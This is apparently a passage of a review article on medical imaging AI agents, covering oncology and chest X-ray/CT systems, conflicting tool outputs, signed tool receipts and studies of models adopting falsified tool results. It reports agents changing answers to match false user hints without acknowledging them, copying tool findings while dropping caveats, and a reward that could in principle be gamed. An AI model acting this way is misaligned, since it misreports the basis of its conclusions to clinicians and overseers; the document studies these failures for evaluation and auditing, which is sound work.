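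In the 2024 version, the agent used GPT-4V, a general model rather than a narrow tool, to read scans for eight of the 11 patients and used MedSAM for only three. GPT-4V was unreliable. According to his case description, Mr. Lee's November scan showed a small lung nodule, but GPT-4V described the November slice as normal. The agent still correctly concluded that his disease had progressed.

### A mutation with a score of 0.52

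In Mrs. Smith's case, GPT-4 treated a borderline classifier score as an established finding. She was taking panitumumab, which does not work on tumours with a KRAS mutation. A biopsy the previous year had found no mutation, but the classifier now predicted one with a probability of 0.52. GPT-4 called this a "newly detected KRAS mutation", concluded that her cancer had become resistant and advised against continuing the drug. It recommended another genetic test, but only to find out which KRAS mutation she had.

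Mrs. Adams scored 0.48 on the same classifier, and GPT-4 treated her tumour as having no mutation. Whether GPT-4 considered this class of drug suitable depended on a difference of 0.04. Mr. Doe also scored 0.52, but GPT-4 wrote more cautiously of a "slight likelihood" of a mutation.

The classifier was probably right about Mrs. Smith's slide, given its results on the other cases. But a score of 0.52 is weak grounds for changing a cancer patient's treatment without a confirmatory test. All four raters marked GPT-4's reasoning about the mutation as correct, even though the text they rated included the score.

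The scoring encouraged the agent to accept its tools' results. The expected statements for Mrs. Smith included the KRAS mutation and stopping panitumumab. For Ms. Xing, the list of expected statements explicitly treats the classifier's prediction as the ground truth, even though it conflicted with her laboratory report. An agent that rejected a doubtful tool result could lose points, so this evaluation can't measure how well GPT-4 handles false results.

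### Can the parts be tested separately?

Ferber and colleagues argue that a system made of separate tools has practical advantages over one large medical model. Hospitals can update the system's knowledge by replacing documents, without retraining anything. Groups with specialised data can build tools that nobody else could. Developers can validate, update and seek regulatory approval for each tool separately, and doctors can inspect each tool's output.

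The transcripts support the last point because they include the tool outputs. A reader can see that Mrs. Smith's "detected" mutation had a score of 0.52 and that Mr. Garcia's ratio compared three tumours with four. These problems would be much harder to find if a single model gave only its conclusions. But someone still has to check for them, and the raters' marks suggest that even specialists may not look for them.

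The study offers little evidence for the rest of the argument. The team did not replace any perception tools and measure the effect. They acknowledge that the tools need better validation, and suggest that a hospital would "simply" replace them with well-tested alternatives such as MSIntuit, a clinical-grade test for microsatellite instability. A better classifier should help, but it might use a different threshold or return its scores in another format, so the whole system would need retesting.

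They replaced only the general model, and both replacements made less than half as many successful tool calls. Testing the tools separately would not have revealed this drop.

### Later systems

The ASCO Post's *AI-Driven Multiagent System for Guiding First-Line Immunotherapy for NSCLC* describes the closest follow-up, in which Federica Corso and colleagues in Milan tested a system on 58 real patients with advanced lung cancer. Its tools included MedGemma for reading scans, MUSK for analysing slides and a model that predicts response to immunotherapy. Four oncologists rated 72% of its statements correct and 6% harmful. The system used tools correctly in 56% of cases, while 25% involved failed calls or missing data.

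These results are worse than those of Ferber and colleagues on every comparable measure except completeness, which was 91%. The two studies differ in their patients, tools and raters, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause. But real medical records normally have missing data, and the fictional cases had been written to contain what the tools needed. The Milan test was also easy in one respect, because all 58 patients had received immunotherapy. It therefore could not show whether the system would recognise someone who should not have it.

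Newer general models now do the measuring too. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) highlights the brain-scan study mentioned earlier, which also tracked tumour volume over time. Volume is a better measure of growth than the area on one slice.

Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment with a current model and clinical-grade classifiers. Among the later cancer systems that Lu and colleagues list, one was tested on ten fictional cases and another on 71 anonymised cases. The largest study, a prospective one with 3,804 patients, evaluated matching patients to clinical trials and did not test whether image tools improve treatment advice.

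## Chest X-ray agents whose tools disagree

The oncology agent had one image classifier for each question. Researchers have released many chest X-ray models that look for the same diseases, so chest X-ray agents often have several classifiers for each question, and these don't always agree.

*MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that much of the later work builds on. GPT-4o runs the agent and can call a classifier that scores 18 findings, two segmentation networks, a model that draws a box around a named finding, a report writer and a generator of synthetic X-rays. It can also ask two medical models, CheXagent and LLaVA-Med, about the image. Both handle many tasks, so they are narrow tools only in a loose sense.

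The agent runs in the ReAct loop described earlier, which ends when GPT-4o has enough information to answer, needs to ask the user something or runs out of time. In one example, the user wanted the main disease marked on an X-ray. GPT-4o called the classifier, which returned 95% for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 86% for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). GPT-4o chose the finding with the higher score, sent "pleural effusion" to the box-drawing tool, displayed the box and answered.

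To test the agent, the team built ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 six-option questions about 675 published patient cases. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the case descriptions, and the team removed those with missing information or ungrounded answers. MedRAX got 63.1% right, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o alone, 39.5% for CheXagent and 28.7% for LLaVA-Med. GPT-4o gained almost seven points from tools that included the two much weaker models. But on SLAKE, an older set of medical image questions, GPT-4o did worse with the tools (82.9%) than alone (85.4%).

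In one ChestAgentBench case, the question was what kind of tube the X-ray showed. The correct answer was a chest tube, which drains air or fluid from around the lung. GPT-4o alone chose an endotracheal tube, which carries air into the windpipe, because of the tube's central position. With the tools, GPT-4o identified the chest tube by combining the report writer's output with answers about the image, even though LLaVA-Med gave a different answer.

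GPT-4o had no information about which tool was more reliable. Fallahpour and colleagues acknowledge that the agent sometimes struggles with contradictory results, particularly when the classifier and a segmentation network differ on a subtle pattern.

### Newer models gain less from the same tools

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *EATS*, reran MedRAX with newer general models and added a memory of past tool use.

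| General model | Alone | In MedRAX | In MedRAX with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025 result) | 56.4% | 63.1% | – |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 63.1% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.4% | 83.1% | 85.7% |

The tools raised GPT-4o's score by 6.7 points but GPT-5.5's by only 0.7, or about 18 of the 2,500 questions. They were the same tools as in 2025, so better ones might help more. The patient cases are also published online, so GPT-5.5 may have seen some of them in training.

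The memory helped GPT-5.5 more than the tools did. After each question, the general model scores every tool call on five criteria, such as whether the result was relevant and whether it agreed with the final answer. On a new question, the agent looks up the most similar earlier ones and sees which tools scored well on them. The scoring doesn't require an answer key, which makes it easy to run, but a tool that shares the general model's mistakes will score well for agreeing with it. The benchmark has three or four questions per patient, so some of the similar questions may have been about the same patient.

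Training a small model can raise its score more than adding tools does. *X-Ragent* started from an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.1% on the benchmark. Training raised this to 67.4% without tools, and adding tools raised it to 71.7%.

### Three classifiers and one patient

Suppose a patient is too ill to stand and has a chest X-ray in bed. Classifiers A and B find no fluid around the lungs. Classifier C finds some, and C is right. A hospital has tested all three on 1,000 earlier patients, with these numbers of correct answers:

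| Classifier | 800 standing patients | 200 patients in bed | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | 120 | 840 |
| B | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| C | 600 | 170 | 770 |

A majority vote gives the wrong answer for this patient, two to one. Trusting the tool that is best on average also fails, because that tool is A, which is wrong here. A rule that uses A for standing patients and C for patients in bed gets this patient right and would be right for 890 of the 1,000 patients.

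The majority vote's overall accuracy depends on whether the classifiers fail on the same patients. If their errors were independent, the vote would be right about 898 times, slightly better than choosing by position. If B is wrong whenever A is wrong, and C's errors are independent of theirs, the vote is right only 830 times, which is worse than using A alone.

With the same overlapping errors, an ideal selector that picked a correct classifier whenever there was one would be right 968 times, but no real system could count on doing this. When the tools disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one must be right, so the ideal selector fails only when all three are wrong. Adding a fourth classifier that flips a coin would raise the ideal selector's score to about 984 without adding any information about the patients.

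### Training a model to choose

Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, use the term "Single-Oracle risk gap" for the difference in error rate between the best single tool and the ideal selector. In the example above, the gap is 16% minus 3.2%, or 12.8 percentage points. They show that the ideal selector's accuracy keeps rising as they add tools, but it would also rise if the added tools guessed at random. Their formal definition is more useful because it compares the best tool with the best possible rule for combining the image, the question and the tools' outputs.

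The results for individual tools are better evidence that the choice of tool matters. Of the six tools tested, CheXagent was the most accurate on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two large American collections, at about 80% on each. On two other collections, VinDr-CXR and RSNA, it was the least accurate, at about 50%. A hospital that chose CheXagent because of the first two results could end up with the least accurate of the six tools for its own patients.

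Gan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general model, to combine the six tools. For each X-ray and disease, the model makes 16 attempts. In each one it calls some of the tools and gives a probability that the disease is present, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The main part of the score is

1 − (p − y)²

where p is the model's probability and y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. If 70% of similar patients have the disease, answering 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while answering 1.0 earns only 0.70. The score is highest when the probability matches the real frequency, so it rewards calibration as well as accuracy. The team evaluated the trained model only by accuracy and F1, however, so it is unclear how well calibrated it became.

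A second, smaller reward compares the model with the majority of the tools it called. The model gains 0.1 if it is right and the majority is wrong, and loses 0.1 if it is wrong and the majority is right. On average, this equals 0.1 times the model's accuracy minus the majority's. Gan and colleagues' proof that this reward pushes the model to outperform the best single tool treats the majority's error rate as fixed. But the model chooses which tools to call, so in principle it could earn the reward by calling weak tools and overruling them. There is no sign that this happened. Gan and colleagues also trained the model more often on cases where about half the tools were wrong, because it can learn the most about choosing between tools from those cases.

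These are averages over six collections of chest X-rays:

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single tool (CheXzero) | 74.7% | 51.0% |
| Best tool for each disease | 73.4% | 51.8% |
| Majority vote, ties count as "no" | 77.6% | 52.8% |
| Majority vote, ties count as "yes" | 70.9% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| Trained model with six tools | 82.2% | 57.8% |

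The trained model beat the best single tool by 7.5 points in accuracy and 6.8 in F1. These gains come from these six datasets, though the paper's introduction attributes them to seven. The seventh was used to test a separately trained model on open questions, where it scored 70.4% on average, compared with 65.7% for the best tool. The majority vote, which needs no training, is a fairer comparison. On the six datasets, the trained model beat the better version of the vote by 4.6 points in accuracy and 5.0 in F1. Changing only the rule for ties moved the vote's accuracy by almost seven points, probably because most patients don't have any given disease.

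Gan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and retested it on three of the collections. Without the reward for overruling the majority, accuracy fell by only about one point and F1 by two. Without the extra training on disagreements, accuracy fell by 2.2 points and F1 by 4.5. The method was nearly as accurate with three tools as with six. With only one tool call allowed, the trained model scored almost exactly the same as CheXagent alone, so it had probably learned to call CheXagent and copy its answer.

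### What happens without training

None of those tests included an untrained model with the same tools. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, 2026) made that comparison, using the same small Qwen model and two medical models, Lingshu and MedGemma, as tools. On 618 multiple-choice questions, Lingshu alone got 70.2% right. Two untrained agents that could call both tools did slightly worse, at 69.3% and 69.6%. The trained agent, TEA-CXA, got 73.8%.

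During training, the model is instructed to pick a tool at random when the tools disagree and answer accordingly. It earns one point for a correct answer, plus small bonuses for using the right format. Over many attempts, it learns which tool tends to be right on which kind of question. Nobody has to label the tools' strengths, but the method needs questions with known answers. Huai and colleagues took theirs from the benchmark they tested on, training on two thirds of it and testing on the remaining third, in rotation. The learned preferences might not hold at another hospital.

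The reported percentages imply that on 174 questions, the tools disagreed and one of them was right. The two untrained agents chose the right tool on 94 and 100 of these, and the trained agent on 111. Always trusting Lingshu would have been right on 98, so the untrained agents were hardly better at resolving conflicts than this fixed rule or a coin flip.

Nearly all the improvement from training came from 55 of the conflicts. The other 119 were from a set where the two tools were about equally accurate, and on those the trained agent chose correctly 67 times and the better untrained agent 66 times. The trained agent seems to have learned which tool is generally better on a type of question, which is useful, but it showed little ability to tell which tool was right about a particular X-ray.

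In one case, Lingshu gave a detailed but wrong justification, while MedGemma gave the correct answer with no justification. An untrained agent chose Lingshu's answer, and the trained one chose MedGemma's. Huai and colleagues suggest that the detail swayed the untrained agent. Well-written rationales had much the same effect on human readers in the chest imaging study mentioned earlier.

### Checking a tool's claim against the image

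*CXRAgent* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to settle conflicts by having the general model look at the X-ray again. After each tool call, the model restates the tool's claim, lists the visible evidence for and against it, and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. If its confidence is low, it calls a different tool. In one case, MedGemma reported that part of the right lung was overinflated. The general model looked for the usual signs, such as a darker lung or a flattened diaphragm, found none and rejected the claim.

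The agent ran with either GPT-4o or Qwen-VL-Max on eleven kinds of question. GPT-4o averaged 59.9% alone, 60.5% with tools and 64.3% with tools and the check. Qwen-VL-Max averaged 60.3%, 63.0% and 65.4% in the same three setups. The check helped both models without any training. It also made them look at the image again, which might have improved their answers even without tools, but Lou and colleagues did not test that.

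The check relies on the same general model that may have misread the X-ray. In a harder test, Lou and colleagues presented all four answer options as if they were tool outputs, so three of the four were wrong. On questions from MIMIC-CXR, on which guessing would score 25%, the check raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 25.6% to 27.7%. In a case the team presents as a failure, a tool reported small effusions on both sides. The general model found supporting evidence on both sides and accepted the claim, but the radiologist's report described a possible effusion only on the left.

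Huang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* that even correct tool outputs can mislead a general model. They gave a Qwen model chest X-rays with the lungs correctly outlined. The outlines fixed wrong answers on 8.1% of the questions but turned right answers wrong on another 5.7%.

They then added a reviewing step, in which the model compares its answers from before and after seeing the outline and picks one. Without training, this step lowered accuracy on all four types of medical image they tested, but it raised accuracy on all four after the model was trained on cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. Newer models also improved. When the answer given after the tool call was always accepted, GPT-5.6 scored 63.5% on the chest X-rays and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 74.8%. With a separately trained reviewer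 and some planning of what to outline, they scored 66.6% and 76.1%.

Lou and colleagues' check worked without training, but this one did not. The tasks differed, since one model judged individual claims and the other chose between two of its own answers. Developers who add a checking step should measure whether it helps, because it can also do harm.

### Differences between groups of patients

An agent that chooses tools case by case may treat groups of patients differently. Xu, Jin and Li (2026), in *DUCX*, ran MedRAX with five general models and compared its results between men and women, and between patients under and over 60. They looked for unfairness in the agent's accuracy when it had called a particular tool, the order in which it called tools, and the wording of its answers.

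Overall accuracy typically differed by two to four points between groups. Among questions where the agent had called a segmentation tool, the largest gap was 50 points. That figure may come from a handful of questions, and it doesn't show that the tool caused the gap, because the agent may have called it on harder questions for one group. For the classifier, the gaps on ChestAgentBench were close to zero. On one set of questions, the agent more often returned to the classifier after displaying an image if the patient was male.

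Xu and colleagues also report a gap of up to 20.8% in equalized odds, which compares error rates between groups separately for each correct answer. That figure is hard to interpret on a multiple-choice test, where option C means something different in every question. Their main point, that some gaps appear only after certain tool calls, is still sound.

On ChestAgentBench, Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the five general models, at 69.1%, even though it is text-only and had to rely entirely on the tools and the wording of the question. Gemini 3 Flash, which can process the X-ray itself, scored 50.6%. Such a large gap in favor of the text-only model suggests that the setup suited some models much better than others.

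### How far the tools' accuracy carries over

When software takes a majority vote, the tools' measured error rates limit the vote's error rate. A vote among three tools is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, so its error rate can't exceed half the sum of the tools' error rates. For the three classifiers above, that is (16% + 20% + 23%)/2, or 29.5%. This limit is loose, but it holds however much the tools' errors overlap, as long as the new patients resemble those in the tests.

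A general model that can overrule the tools has no such limit, because it can be wrong when all of them are right. Huai and colleagues' figures imply that the better of their two untrained agents did this on at least six questions. In a more striking example from Lou and colleagues' results, CheXagent alone identified the view of an X-ray, such as front or side, 97.5% of the time, but the full agent, which ran on GPT-4o and had CheXagent among its tools, scored 74.0%. GPT-4o scored 79.0% without any tools.

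An agent can also be right to overrule all its tools. Huai and colleagues' trained agent answered at least nine questions correctly when neither tool had. A developer could prevent such overruling by having software accept only answers that at least one tool had returned. The system would then miss those questions, but it could no longer give a wrong answer when all the tools were right.

At the other extreme, the general model only reports what the tool returns, as in CXReasonAgent. It is then almost as accurate as the tool, but it also repeats the tool's errors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may pass on incorrect evidence and that they have not established whether it can detect such evidence.

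Training a model to overrule its tools also weakens the argument that each tool can be replaced separately. Gan and colleagues' model learned when to trust six particular tools. If a hospital replaced one of them with a more accurate classifier, the model might keep overruling it in the cases where the old one failed. The hospital might then have to retrain the model as well as retest the system. A reviewer could see from the trace that the model had overruled four of the six tools, but could not tell from the tools' outputs alone whether it had a good reason.

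## A chest CT agent built to be inspected

*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest CT system designed so that clinicians can trace each finding in a report to its source. It is different from RadAgents, the chest X-ray system mentioned earlier. The paper compares RadAgent with CT-Chat, a vision-language model that generates a report directly from a CT scan, with no explanation of how it reached its findings.

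RadAgent starts with a draft report from CT-Chat. Qwen3, a general model with 14 billion parameters, then works through a checklist of nine areas, from the airways to implanted devices, and selects what to investigate and which of ten tools to call at each step. One tool scores the scan for 18 conditions, two outline organs or fluid, three extract flat slices from the three-dimensional scan, and one adjusts the contrast. The other three return text. Two of them use CT-Chat, one to write the draft and the other to answer questions about the whole scan. The third uses Gemma 3, a general-purpose Google model, to answer questions about slices. Like two of the tools in MedRAX, CT-Chat and Gemma 3 are narrow only in a loose sense.

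After each tool call, Qwen3 updates a running list of findings, and the final report summarises the last version of that list. A clinician who opens the trace can read every tool call and its result, Qwen3's stated reasoning, and the list of findings at each step. The report doesn't have to mention the tools, and Qwen3 is instructed to settle contradictions by majority and leave none in the report, so a clinician has to open the trace to learn that two tools disagreed.

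### How training shaped the tool calls

The team trained Qwen3 with reinforcement learning, as Gan and colleagues trained their chest X-ray model, using eight attempts at a report for each training scan. For the first 90 of 150 training steps, each attempt's score was

R = Q + 0.5D + 0.5C + 0.1S

Q measures the report's quality as the sum of two F1 scores, one for 18 common conditions and one for all abnormal findings, with half credit for the right abnormality in the wrong place. D is the share of available tools the model used. C is the share of tool calls that produced either text suitable for the report or an input to a later call, and S is the share that ran without an error.

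For the remaining steps, the team cut the weights on D and C to 0.2 and had another language model rate how well the tool calls followed the checklist and fitted together. Without this rating, Qwen3 stopped following the checklist. Including it from the start made the reports worse, because it led Qwen3 to try fewer sequences of tools.

No term in the score compares the report's sentences with what the tools returned, so the agent could ignore those results and still score well if its report happened to match the radiologist's.

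After training, Qwen3 mostly used CT-Chat's draft, the classifier and repeated questions to CT-Chat. Its instructions tell it to double-check findings with several tools, but asking CT-Chat about its own draft is a weak check. The classifier comes from the same research project as CT-Chat, so it may miss some of the same findings.

### From a tool call to a sentence

Roschewitz and colleagues print two abridged traces. In one, Qwen3 had reached the last checklist item, which covers devices such as catheters and pacemakers. It queried CT-Chat, which returned "Please provide the CT volume." Qwen3 then called a tool that extracted five evenly spaced slices and queried Gemma about them. Gemma's response listed several catheters with their tips in the large vein above the heart (slices 1 to 3), a surgical clip in the right chest wall (slices 3 to 5), and a possible pacemaker lead. It added that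 cardiac imaging might be needed to confirm the lead.

The final report contains the sentence "A surgical clip is noted in the right chest wall" and also mentions the catheters and the possible lead. Qwen3 copied Gemma's wording closely but left out the slice numbers and the advice about further imaging.

The slice numbers are a reason to doubt the finding. The file names show that the extracted slices were about 50 apart in a scan of roughly 300. If the scan covered about 30 cm of the patient's chest, neighbouring extracted slices were about 5 cm apart, and a single clip visible on three of them would be about 10 cm long. Surgical clips are usually no longer than about a centimetre. Gemma may have seen several clips, a wire or nothing at all. Roschewitz and colleagues present this trace as an example of recovery from a failed tool call, and they don't include a radiologist's report that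 would show whether the patient had clips or a wire. A clinician would need the trace as well as the report to notice the problem and check the slices.

In the other trace, CT-Chat's draft mentioned tiny nodules in both lungs, while the classifier rated nodules as negative with a probability of 0.43. Qwen3 kept the finding. That may be correct, since a classifier can easily miss a nodule a few millimetres wide, but the printed reasoning doesn't mention the conflict.

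The same report contains the sentence "Devices like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips were present," which nearly repeats the checklist item. The origin of this odd sentence is easy to find in the trace, which shows that Qwen3 queried CT-Chat about devices, received a positive answer, and then reported the whole list.

### Accuracy and misleading hints

On the test scans from CT-RATE, a public collection from one hospital, RadAgent beat CT-Chat by 5.8 points in macro-F1 and 5.1 points in micro-F1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 18 conditions, while micro-F1 pools all the cases and so gives common conditions more weight. (Roschewitz and colleagues' project page still lists gains of 6.0 and 5.4 points, from an earlier version of the paper.)

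The relative gains were 35.4% and 18.6%, which implies that macro-F1 rose from about 16% to 22% and micro-F1 from about 27% to 33%, so both systems still make many errors. The comparison somewhat favours RadAgent, because its training rewarded F1 on the same 18 conditions. But RadAgent also beat CT-Chat on scans from Duke University's hospitals, which it had not trained on. Before training, the agent had significantly lower micro-F1 than CT-Chat on the Duke scans, so access to the tools alone does not explain the improvement.

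To test whether a user could mislead the system, the team took 1,000 scans and added a hint to each request, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification". They ran each scan once with a true hint and once with a false one. Of the answers that had been right without a hint, 83.7% of RadAgent's and 58.9% of CT-Chat's were still right after a false hint. RadAgent might have gotten some of the rest wrong even without the false hint, because Qwen3's output varies from run to run.

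The team measured faithfulness by taking the cases where an answer changed to match the hint and calculating the share in which the system acknowledged the hint, either in the report or in the process that led to it. RadAgent scored 37.0% and CT-Chat 0%. The published counts imply that about 165 of RadAgent's answers changed to match the hint and that it acknowledged the hint in 61 of them. In the other 104 or so, a reviewer who read the whole trace would have found no mention of the hint.

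Roschewitz and colleagues treat 37.0% as an upper bound because the language model that judged the acknowledgements sometimes made mistakes. The judging rule was also lenient, accepting statements such as "The user suggests bronchiectasis, which is consistent with the findings", which mention the hint but present the findings as independent support. CT-Chat's zero is unsurprising because it produces only a report, and radiology reports rarely discuss what the person requesting them suggested.

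### What a trace can establish

An auditor may want a record of the tool's run and output, evidence that the report sentence matches that output, and evidence that the output caused the sentence. On its own, a trace supplies only the record, which is reliable only if ordinary software writes it. The trace also contains the text needed to check for a match, but somebody still has to compare the output with the sentence. In RadAgent's device example, that comparison shows that the advice about further imaging is missing.

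To find out whether a tool's output caused an answer, researchers have to change the output and see whether the answer changes. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six models that can zoom in on parts of a picture, replacing each close-up a model requested with a random crop from elsewhere in the same picture. On one benchmark, the accuracy of DeepEyes, one of the models, barely changed, from 83.3% to 83.8%. Someone reading its original traces would see it zoom in and then answer, and would probably assume that the close-up had helped.

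Another model, Mini-o3, fell from 87.8% to 23.6% in the same test. The drop overstates how much information the model got from the close-ups, because it often kept requesting more until it reached the limit on tool calls. But accuracy remained well below normal even when the researchers forced models to answer at the limit. None of these pictures were medical scans.

There is less evidence from medicine. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, masked the image region that a chest X-ray agent had supposedly used in 77 cases. The agent's Brier score, the average squared difference between its stated probability and the truth, worsened from 0.441 to 0.470. This doesn't establish the team's conclusion that the visual evidence was integral to the agent's decisions, because the test did not include masking other regions of the same size, which might have done as much damage.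 The version tested also took its evidence scores from a source that the team itself describes as non-visual. An agent that always answered 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25, far better than this one's.

### Signed receipts

Software can secure the record and do much of the matching. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a system in which the software that runs the tools creates a receipt for every call. The receipt contains an ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some key facts from the output, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short string computed from data, and it almost certainly changes if the data change. The software signs the ID, name, time and hashes with a secret key that the general model never receives, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened.

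The general model receives the tool's output and the receipt's ID. It writes an answer and labels each claim by its source, such as a direct tool result, an inference or a search that found nothing. The software then looks up the receipt, checks its signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts. For example, the receipt would have to record three nodules if the model wrote "three nodules", or zero results if it wrote "no nodules found".

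Basu states that changing the recorded count would invalidate the signature, but in the printed format the signature doesn't cover the count or the key facts. Someone with access to the stored receipts could alter either one, and an auditor would need the original output to detect the change.

Basu tested the system on 1,200 artificial answers with deliberate errors and 600 without. The answers came from everyday tasks such as searching email.

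| Type of error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% |
| Source the model never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six error types were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. The system also wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. If 50 of a hospital's 1,000 reports contained such errors, software with the 87% and 4% rates would flag about 44 of them, along with 38 correct reports. Checking those 38 would be a reasonable amount of extra work for the errors found.

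A receipt can be valid even when the tool's output is wrong. If Gemma hallucinated the surgical clip, its receipt would still be genuine and the report sentence would match it. Basu acknowledges this limit, and also that receipts can't catch faulty reasoning and may miss a subtly misleading paraphrase. Claims that NabaOS marked "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the errors came from wrong data in the tool's output. Medical image tools are wrong much more often than a simulated email search, so that figure would probably be lower in radiology. Matching claims to receipts would also be harder for RadAgent than for a system that works with measurements, because much of its tools' output is free text.

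A report and a trace can also both be genuine but belong to different patients. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of mix-up by attaching valid records to the wrong claims. With a citation and a separate log, software detected only 18% of the swapped claims. Detection rose to 99% with the paper's own receipt, which links the sentence's exact position in the answer to the source passage, the source's version and the sequence of events in that run.

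Hu and colleagues test separately whether the passage supports the claim. Their stricter test still accepted about 7% of unsupported claims. They worked with text documents and assumed the software recording the run was trustworthy.

### When only text reaches the general model

RadAgent's Qwen3 never receives the scan, so it can't invent a finding by misreading the pixels. But CT-Chat and Gemma can, and Qwen3 may then repeat the invented findings as tool results.

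The brain-scan system described in *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis* relies more on segmentation and measurement. Its 24 tools run on local computers, and the general model receives only text and references to image files, which also keeps patients' scans off commercial servers. In its best arrangement, GPT-5.4 made exactly the expected tool calls in 64 cases, but 17 of the answers still contained at least one error. The researchers cite this as evidence that the tools limit the system's accuracy.

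A general model that receives only "tumour volume: 0" can't check the scan to see whether the tumour has gone or the segmentation tool has missed it. One patient had a tumour volume of zero on two successive scans. Every arrangement of agents classified this as a complete response to treatment, but the expert label was stable disease. The models could have avoided this mistake without seeing the scan, because zero followed by zero is no change. They can also compare the scans' metadata and check the images' alignment through text. But they can't detect when a plausible volume comes from an outline around the wrong tissue.

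Text can also introduce information about the wrong patient. *EviAgent* (Qi, Bu et al., 2026) uses a multimodal model to plan the reading of a chest X-ray and then to write the report from an extracted list of evidence. That evidence can include reports on four similar past patients, so a sentence in the new report could match something in the trace and still describe one of those patients.

EviAgent's gains were also uneven. On MIMIC-CXR, its score for agreement with radiologists' reports on 14 findings was 43.6, compared with 26.1 for the same general model alone. On CheXpert Plus, the scores were 30.4 and 27.3. Both the classifier's training data and the past reports came from MIMIC-CXR, which probably explains much of the difference between the two gains.

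*A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification* (Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and takes the final decision away from the general model. Its system answers questions such as whether the liver is to the left of the spleen on a CT slice. The general model helps turn the question into a structured query, a detector draws a box around each organ, and ordinary software compares the positions of the boxes. The system answered 94.1% of 938 questions correctly, while the general model alone got 51.6% right, about the same as guessing.

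Because a fixed rule computes the answer from the boxes, an auditor already knows that the tool's output determined the answer. The team could also trace each of the 55 errors to a stage: 28 to imprecise boxes, 12 to organs the detector missed and 15 to misinterpreted questions. But this design works only when software can calculate the answer from the tool's output. One of RadAgent's reports concluded that hazy patches in the lungs suggest viral pneumonia, and nobody has a comparable rule for making that judgment.

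## What general models do when a tool returns a false result

Researchers can also measure how a general model handles a tool's mistakes by changing the tool's output and seeing how the model answers. A good tool makes few mistakes, so experimenters usually plant false results instead of waiting for real errors. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 models on everyday tasks in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. Roy, Rashid and Mia did it with radiology images in a much smaller pilot, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. In both studies, the false results looked like normal output, not like a crash or damaged data.

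### Three tools with planted errors

Yang and colleagues gave the models a web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that reads a document and reports back) and a code executor, which runs programs the models write.

For the search test, another language model rewrote the results for 418 factual questions to support a wrong answer. In the main version, the wrong answer was easy to confuse with the right one. For example, the results named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office. In the sub-agent test, the models had to summarise papers and novels, and each report from the sub-agent contained one false headline claim. In the code test, software multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor of up to two, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

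| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate covers only items that a model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. The models therefore gave up a large share of answers they could get right by themselves. Even when the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the models repeated it 12.6% of the time.

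The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5.4-nano and Muse-Glimmer-30B each solved about 93% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but their override rates were 60.2% and 4.7%. The code average also mixes obvious errors with subtle ones. Across all models, the override rate was 15.5% when the sign was reversed and 50.9% when it was not. A medical tool's errors will often be subtle, since a cardiothoracic ratio of 0.58 is as plausible a result as 0.42.

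A model has some reason to trust a search over its own memory, because facts change, but the override rate was still 53.9% on questions whose answers never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after a search returned false results. The test was severe in that every relevant result was rewritten, so a model that searched again would usually find the same falsehood.

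Yang and colleagues also ran 90 of the search questions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These stronger models adopted the false answer about half the time and had override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. Each model answered each question only once with the tool, so the figures are imprecise. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% interval runs from 14% to 55%.

Errors from two tools add up. In another test, six models had to find a literary fact, look up its value in a table and use that value in a calculation. They got about 98% of these tasks right when both tools worked. When both tools returned false results, accuracy fell to 26.2% with the sub-agent and 19.8% with search.

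### When following a false result is reasonable

A model can have a high override rate and still be using good judgement. Suppose a general model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, a tool is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 30% of cases, and the tool is right in three quarters of those. If the model has no other information about the patient, its best policy is to follow the tool every time, which gives an override rate of 100%.

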